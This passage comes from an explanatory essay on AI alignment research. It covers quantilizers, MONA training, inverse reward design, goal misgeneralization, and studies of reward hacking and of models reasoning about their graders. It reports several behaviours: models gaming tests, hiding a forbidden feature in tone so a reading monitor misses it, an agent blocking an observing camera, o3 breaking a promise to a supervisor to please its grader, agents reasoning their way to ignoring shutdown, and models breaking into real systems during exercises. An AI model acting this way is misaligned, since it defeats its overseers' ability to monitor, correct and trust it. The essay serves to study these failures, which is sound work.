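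Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful version called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a *base distribution* D, which gives each plan a probability, such as the probability that the factory's human managers would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score, keeps the top plans whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to D. With q = 0.01, this is like collecting a huge number of the managers' plans and picking one at random from the top 1%.

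Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. The quantilizer discards most of the plans, and the probabilities of the rest have to grow to add up to 1. They grow by a factor of 1/q, so the probability Q(a) that it picks plan a satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm that plan a does and the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. The expected harm is then

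Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

So a quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much expected harm as the managers would. Suppose one in a million of the managers' plans involves drugging the inspector, which would do $1 billion in damage, and the others do no hidden harm. The expected harm from one of their plans is $1,000. With q = 0.01, the expected harm from a quantilizer's plan is at most $100,000, and each plan has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of involving drugging the inspector. If drugging him gives the highest score, an agent that picks the highest-scored plan will do it every time.

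The bound holds however badly the evaluator misjudges plans, and the designers don't need to know which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score. The drawback is a less ambitious plan. If scores follow a bell curve, a plan from the top 1% scores on average about 2.7 standard deviations above a typical one, while the best of a million scores about 4.9 above.

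Everitt and colleagues applied a similar idea to their robot with the faulty reward sensor. Suppose there are 100 rooms, at least ten have a true reward of 0.9 or more, and one might give a false reading. A robot that settles in the room with the highest reading could end up with a true reward of nearly 0. If it instead chooses at random among the rooms that read at least 0.9, at most about one in ten of those rooms has a false reading, so the robot's average true reward is at least about 0.81. Everitt and colleagues left open how an agent could work out the right threshold for itself.

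### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers a single choice and weakens quickly over a series of choices. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of a quantilizer that trades on the stock market and makes a new choice each day, which can do far more harm than the bound for one day. With q = 0.01, any one action is at most 100 times more likely than under the base distribution, but a particular series of three can be a million (100³) times more likely. A three-step crime that managers would commit once in a billion opportunities could happen once in a thousand. Designers can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a whole plan at once, but then they need a base distribution over whole plans.

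The guarantee also requires that the harm the score leaves out is never negative, or at least that hidden benefits have a limit. Suppose half the managers' plans have a hidden benefit of $1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of $1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, so the bound of 100 times the average is also zero. But if the costly plans get higher scores, the quantilizer picks only those and loses $1,000 each time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no limit, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

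Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the points fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. However, they clearly did better than imitating human players only in the hopping game, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

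### Where would the base distribution come from?

Turner and Baker ask what the base distribution would be, and how designers could set q so that most of the plans it keeps lead to real diamonds. They doubt this is possible if every sequence of actions is equally likely. A typical random sequence achieves nothing, so the bound would allow only a small multiple of a very small risk. But for the same reason, the top 1% would contain hardly any useful plans. To reach the useful ones, designers would have to make q so small that the bound would be too loose to limit the risk.

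Human behaviour is a better starting point. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may leave some failures out of a reward function, but shouldn't make those mistakes often in practice. The managers might never think to put "don't poison the river" in the score, but hardly any of their plans would poison it. Designers could also use a language model trained to imitate people, have it write many plans, and pick one at random from those that score best. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* noted that such models are trained on a great deal of fiction, so they may give a skewed picture of what people would do.

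A base distribution of human plans also limits what the agent can achieve. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer does roughly as well as someone who reads a hundred human plans and picks one of the best. If only one human plan in a trillion would cure a disease, q would have to be about a trillionth, and the bound would allow a trillion times the ordinary level of harm. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people can almost do already. Their safety comes from imitating people, so it weakens as designers ask for results that people would hardly ever achieve.

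### Approval one step at a time

Designers can also limit how far ahead the agent plans for its reward. In 2014, Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take whichever action an overseer would approve of most. The overseer considers where the action might lead, so the agent can take part in long projects without a long-term goal of its own.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into a training method. (Shah, who debated Turner about direct goals, is its senior author.) Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximise its reward for the current action plus all the rewards it can expect later:

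reward now + expected future rewards

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second part with the overseer's opinion:

reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful this action will be later

The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Suppose the factory AI could move the vault's camera today so that it can fake the count tomorrow. Ordinary training rewards the move because of tomorrow's count. Under MONA, tomorrow's count has no effect on how training adjusts today's action, and the overseer has no reason to approve of moving the camera. Training won't favour the move as long as the overseer rates it no higher than leaving the camera alone, even if the overseer doesn't realise that the move is part of a trick.

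Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by bad programs that passed. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject the loan. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, by describing the same finances more harshly for some nationalities. With MONA, it made about the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality.
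- A simulated agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game after the first. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

In the loan experiment, the monitor could read everything the model wrote but still missed the hidden message. Letting an evaluator see the agent's reasoning may therefore not be enough to make the evaluator safe. But the penalty may not have taught the model to hide anything. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead.

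The method also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In another test, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision counted as approval for the summary. The model soon learned to pass the nationality on to the copy.

### What approval doesn't prevent

MONA removes the incentive for tricks that take several steps, but not for those that take only one. A model can still flatter a user in a single reply, or write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but acknowledge that it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. So Turner's worry about an action that consists of three paragraphs of persuasive English still applies. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough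 to judge accurately, but admit that nobody knows how small that is for a superhuman AI.

A model might also acquire a lasting goal in some way other than training and follow it over many steps, even though no reward encouraged it to.

MONA also makes systems less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion partly through a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it, so MONA would have trouble producing anything similar. Because of this loss of ability, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, whose tricks people can usually still catch. Their experiments support their claim about tricks that take several steps, but only in small settings built to contain such a trick.

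### Treating the score as evidence

Quantilizers and approval-directed agents still try to score well, though with less freedom. An agent could instead treat the score as a clue to what its designers want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed one version of this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Designers usually write a reward function with particular conditions in mind, and test it only under those conditions. So the agent assumes that the function led to good results there, and works out which true goals would explain the designers' choice:

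P(true goal | score) ∝ P(score | true goal, test conditions) × P(true goal)

Suppose the designers told the factory AI to count hard clear stones, and tested it in a mine that contained no moissanite. The rule would have worked equally well there whether they wanted diamonds or any hard clear stone, so if both goals seemed equally likely before the test, they still do. The AI then learns that it can grow 1,000 moissanites or make 10 diamonds. The moissanites are worth 1,000 if the designers want any hard clear stone and nothing if they want diamonds, while the diamonds are worth 10 in both cases.

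An agent that is uncertain about its goal but maximises expected value will still grow the moissanites, because they are worth 500 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their agent choose the plan with the best result under the least favourable goal it still thought possible. A factory AI that is cautious in this way makes the diamonds. In their experiments, a robot whose designers had thought only about grass and dirt learned to avoid lava, which the reward function didn't cover. But such an agent may also avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless or useful.

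The factory AI could also ask whether moissanite counts. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose asking reduces the value of the outcome by 1 but lets the AI choose the better plan. It then expects an average of 504 (1,000 half the time and 10 the other half, minus 1 for asking), compared with 500 if it doesn't ask. It has no reason to drug the person first, because a drugged answer wouldn't tell it anything. The AI benefits from knowing the answer and doesn't care which answer it gets, so it avoids the conflict that Turner objects to.

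The same reasoning can make an agent willing to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the user always stops harmful plans and allows good ones, letting the user decide is worth 6 on average. But if the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting the user decide is worth only 6 − 10e. Once the agent believes e is above 0.4, it expects to do better by ignoring the user.

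### When the agent misunderstands its evaluator

An agent that learns from a person has to assume something about how the person's words and actions relate to what they want. Suppose the factory AI believes that the inspector misidentifies 1% of stones, when in fact he always mistakes moissanite for diamond. The AI would expect him to count 1% of moissanites if the designers want only diamonds, and 99% if they want moissanites too. Each moissanite he counts therefore multiplies the odds that the designers want moissanites by 99. After two, an AI that started at even odds is about 99.99% sure, and it grows moissanites while sincerely trying to help.

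An agent that is uncertain about its goal may also stop asking people about it. Arbital's discussion of *fully updated deference* points out that such an agent accepts correction only because it expects to learn something. Once it believes it has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to listen to them, even if the true goal was never among the possibilities it considered. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible goals gives the agent a reason to ignore an order to shut down. Designers would still have to describe the evaluator's mistakes well enough for the agent to recognise them, though they wouldn't have to list every plan that might fool an evaluator.

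## Do trained models pursue the task or the score?

The designs for safer agents assume that people can choose an agent's goal. In practice, companies train AI systems by scoring their behaviour, which doesn't determine what the systems end up wanting. Even if the factory's inspector never made a mistake, an AI that wanted diamonds would earn the same rewards as one that wanted large numbers or one that wanted sparkle, as long as all three always occurred together.

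Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a simple case of this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

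*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found that the coin mattered little to a trained agent. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even this small difference may have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and would run past it.

Moving the coin shows whether an agent pursues the coin or the right-hand end, but an agent that goes to the coin could still be pursuing either the coin or the reward, because the coin still earns the reward. Separating all three goals would require the agent to believe that something else now earns the reward, such as touching the left-hand wall.

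| What the agent wants | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in the middle | Coin in the middle, but the agent believes the left-hand wall earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes right | Goes to the middle | Goes to the middle |
| The right-hand end | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right |
| The reward, if it knows what earns it | Goes right | Goes to the middle | Goes left |

Language models have beliefs about how people score them, and researchers can change those beliefs. They can't do this with a CoinRun agent, which can't understand an explanation of new rules.

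### Why Turner expected models not to want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that a trained agent probably won't care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

He imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's computations at that moment are about rubbish, bins and how to pick things up, so the reward strengthens those computations. The AI may later learn that the button causes the reward, but it has no motive to press it, because its training never strengthened a wish for reward. It might avoid the button, since pressing it could train the AI to stop putting rubbish away.

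One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people don't make that their main aim.

Turner allowed for exceptions. If an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, training can strengthen those thoughts. He also noted that training on many different tasks might favour a desire for reward, because it would help across tasks, unlike a liking for mazes. And he hadn't yet analysed training that starts from a language model. Today's leading models fit these exceptions well, since they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins and are then trained on a wide range of tasks. Turner has since said he thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he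 did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned the concept.

Turner's argument also depends on the learning algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner later specified that his essay was about algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan for reward.

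### Correct answers reached for the wrong reasons

Rewarding only correct answers might not be enough if reward strengthens the thoughts behind an answer. Turner suggested this possibility to Azarbal and colleagues (2025), who tested it in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*.

Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems along with some tests for checking the programs. One test for each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating a particular case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack. When they told the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case, 28% of its answers were hacks. They generated ten answers to each problem, threw out the hacks and checked the rest, which left 146 honest answers. Then they trained the model to reproduce these answers, but removed the instruction that had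 encouraged hacking.

The model then hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it was trained on was honest. When Azarbal and colleagues left the instruction in place, training on honest answers made the model hack less.

They think the reasoning that came before the answers was responsible. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake and considered working around it, then wrote a correct program. Training on this answer teaches the model to write the correct program, but also to think about working around tests. In half the honest answers, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them.

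Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did when the instruction was left in during training. This suggests the effect doesn't depend only on a hidden peculiarity of GPT-4o-mini's writing.

Turner counts the result as a success for his view of reward. But the training used imitation rather than reward, and it covered only one kind of task. Azarbal and colleagues also didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct check of their explanation. One commenter pointed out that training a model to write a certain kind of reasoning isn't the same as strengthening the computation inside the network that produced an answer. The experiment is good evidence about training a model to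 write such reasoning, but Turner's original claim was about strengthening the computation.

It also supports Shah's argument that designers have to judge a model's reasons as well as its results, because a judge who looked only at the finished programs would have found nothing wrong with the training data.

### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

More often, a model learns to cheat because training rewards cheating. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to exploit the tests in its own coding exercises. Those models then behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to coding. This is surprising if training only strengthens behaviour that earned a reward, because the new behaviour had earned none.

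Because Anthropic didn't release its models or training details, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, they described the exploits to the models and asked them not to use any. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the exploits, then gave them the exercises without hints. In both versions, a program earned most of its reward by passing the tests.

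All four models learned to exploit the tests in the first version, and two did in the second. The effect on their other behaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's rate of bad behaviour over six evaluations. After the training with invented documents, the highest average was 12.8%, but most of that came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, in which the model behaved badly 65% of the time. Its average over the other five was about 2.4%.

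Other comparisons make the cause harder to identify. Two of the four models behaved worse after reading the documents, before they had practised any exploits. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the hints, the largest model learned to exploit the tests but behaved better than before in the other evaluations. So learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour more widely, but not reliably, and some of the change may come from how the model learned about cheating.

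### Asking for the cheating

A model that cheats after people ask it not to may learn to ignore what people want, as well as how to cheat. *Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent the first lesson by asking for the cheating during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of unwanted behaviour but changed the instructions to request it, for instance by asking for a program that works only on the tests provided. The models were then less likely to cheat when nobody asked them to, and they kept most of the skills the training was meant to teach. Requests that already tended to produce the unwanted behaviour before training worked better.

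With inoculation, the model learns to connect cheating with a request to cheat. Azarbal and colleagues did the opposite. They encouraged hacking while collecting the answers and removed the encouragement for training, so their model learned to think about hacking when given ordinary requests.

Behaviour trained under one instruction can also appear under others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, with an instruction telling each copy that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The copies later misbehaved under several other instructions, including a harmless one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) also warns that repeating the training instruction, or a similar one, can bring the unwanted behaviour back.

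Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation, and their instruction to hack led to the highest average rate of bad behaviour. A reader thought this conflicted with Anthropic's results. They agreed with the reader that it was hard to conclude much, because rates of bad behaviour were low overall and the margins of error were wide. Inoculation can make cheating less general, but designers can't assume it has removed the habit of cheating.

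### How much leading models think about scoring

A model can exploit tests out of habit, without reasoning about who scores it. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for explicit reasoning about scoring or oversight that wasn't part of the situation given to the model. They call this *metagaming*, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game.

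The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage of training that aimed only to make it more capable, before any safety training. In tests of whether it would behave as intended, o3 recognised that it was in such a test 2% of the time at the start of this stage and 20.6% at the end. Other reasoning about scoring also increased, including in tests of difficult engineering work. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because this kind of reasoning also became more common in tests where the length of o3's reasoning stayed about the same.

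A model can think about a grader without obeying it. In one test, o3 reasoned about oversight (metagaming) more and more as training went on, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the large fall is hard to interpret, because o3 may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight.

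In ordinary use, written metagaming is rare. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

Evidence from other models suggests that some of this reasoning never appears in writing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarises several reports. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader that neither the instructions nor the model's writing mentioned. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward. METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

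### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a test close to the one in the table's last column. In a simple version, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, while a stray note indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. But this example was hand-picked, and models often suspect that such notes are traps.

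To avoid suspicion, the researchers changed the model's beliefs through further training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If both copies use the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

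They also used this method to test a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish its work without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
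|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, and one that cared only about finishing would have broken its promise in both cases. A second test of honesty gave a similar result.

In the tests of programming style, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. So o3 wasn't simply becoming more responsive to everyone's preferences. The grader's influence clearly grew in two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed in the other two.

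Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they thought they knew. They trained three models to please the grader, the user or the leadership, and the method correctly identified all three on short programming tasks. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because its training hadn't worked well. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit tests. The average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

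*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that Anthropic's Opus models act on something more like an overpowering urge than a goal, even the goal of fooling a judge. One reply pointed to the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which o3's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. That is evidence against a fixed urge in o3, but the experiments didn't test Opus.

The study also followed only one training run and used mostly short tasks. It tested versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so it doesn't show how the released model would behave. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, so if another model showed no effect, the documents might just not have worked. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a way to get something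 else.

### What this means for Turner and Shah

Exploiting a test doesn't by itself contradict Turner, since a model can cheat out of habit without any interest in reward. The promise experiment is a more serious challenge. When the late version of o3 believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually left its task unfinished, although it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task done. This is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, a model that prefers reward without the task.

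The result doesn't show that reward was the model's main goal in general, and Turner always accepted that agents might care about reward to some extent. His account of how reward works may explain the result. If a model already thinks about graders, and those thoughts help it score well on many tasks, training will strengthen them. As Turner said, reward can shape a model without becoming its goal, but this process can also produce a model that seeks reward.

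The evidence for Shah's claim that direct goals go wrong in training is stronger. CoinRun's reward was always correct, but the agents still learned to run to the wrong place. Their apparent goal was a location in the game, not anybody's judgement. A model can also cause harm by pursuing its assigned task too single-mindedly. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, and found recklessness but no evidence of goals beyond the exercise.

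However, the CoinRun mistake was fairly easy to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents learned to find the coin wherever it was, even if training only placed it within the last fifth of each level. These changes worked because running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

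Designers can't correct reward-seeking in the same way, because no training level can reward an agent for ignoring what earns reward. If the agent guesses wrongly about the grader, training may only teach it to guess better. A model that seeks reward can look exactly like one that wants to do the task as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, so Højmark and colleagues recommend checking models for reward-seeking throughout training.
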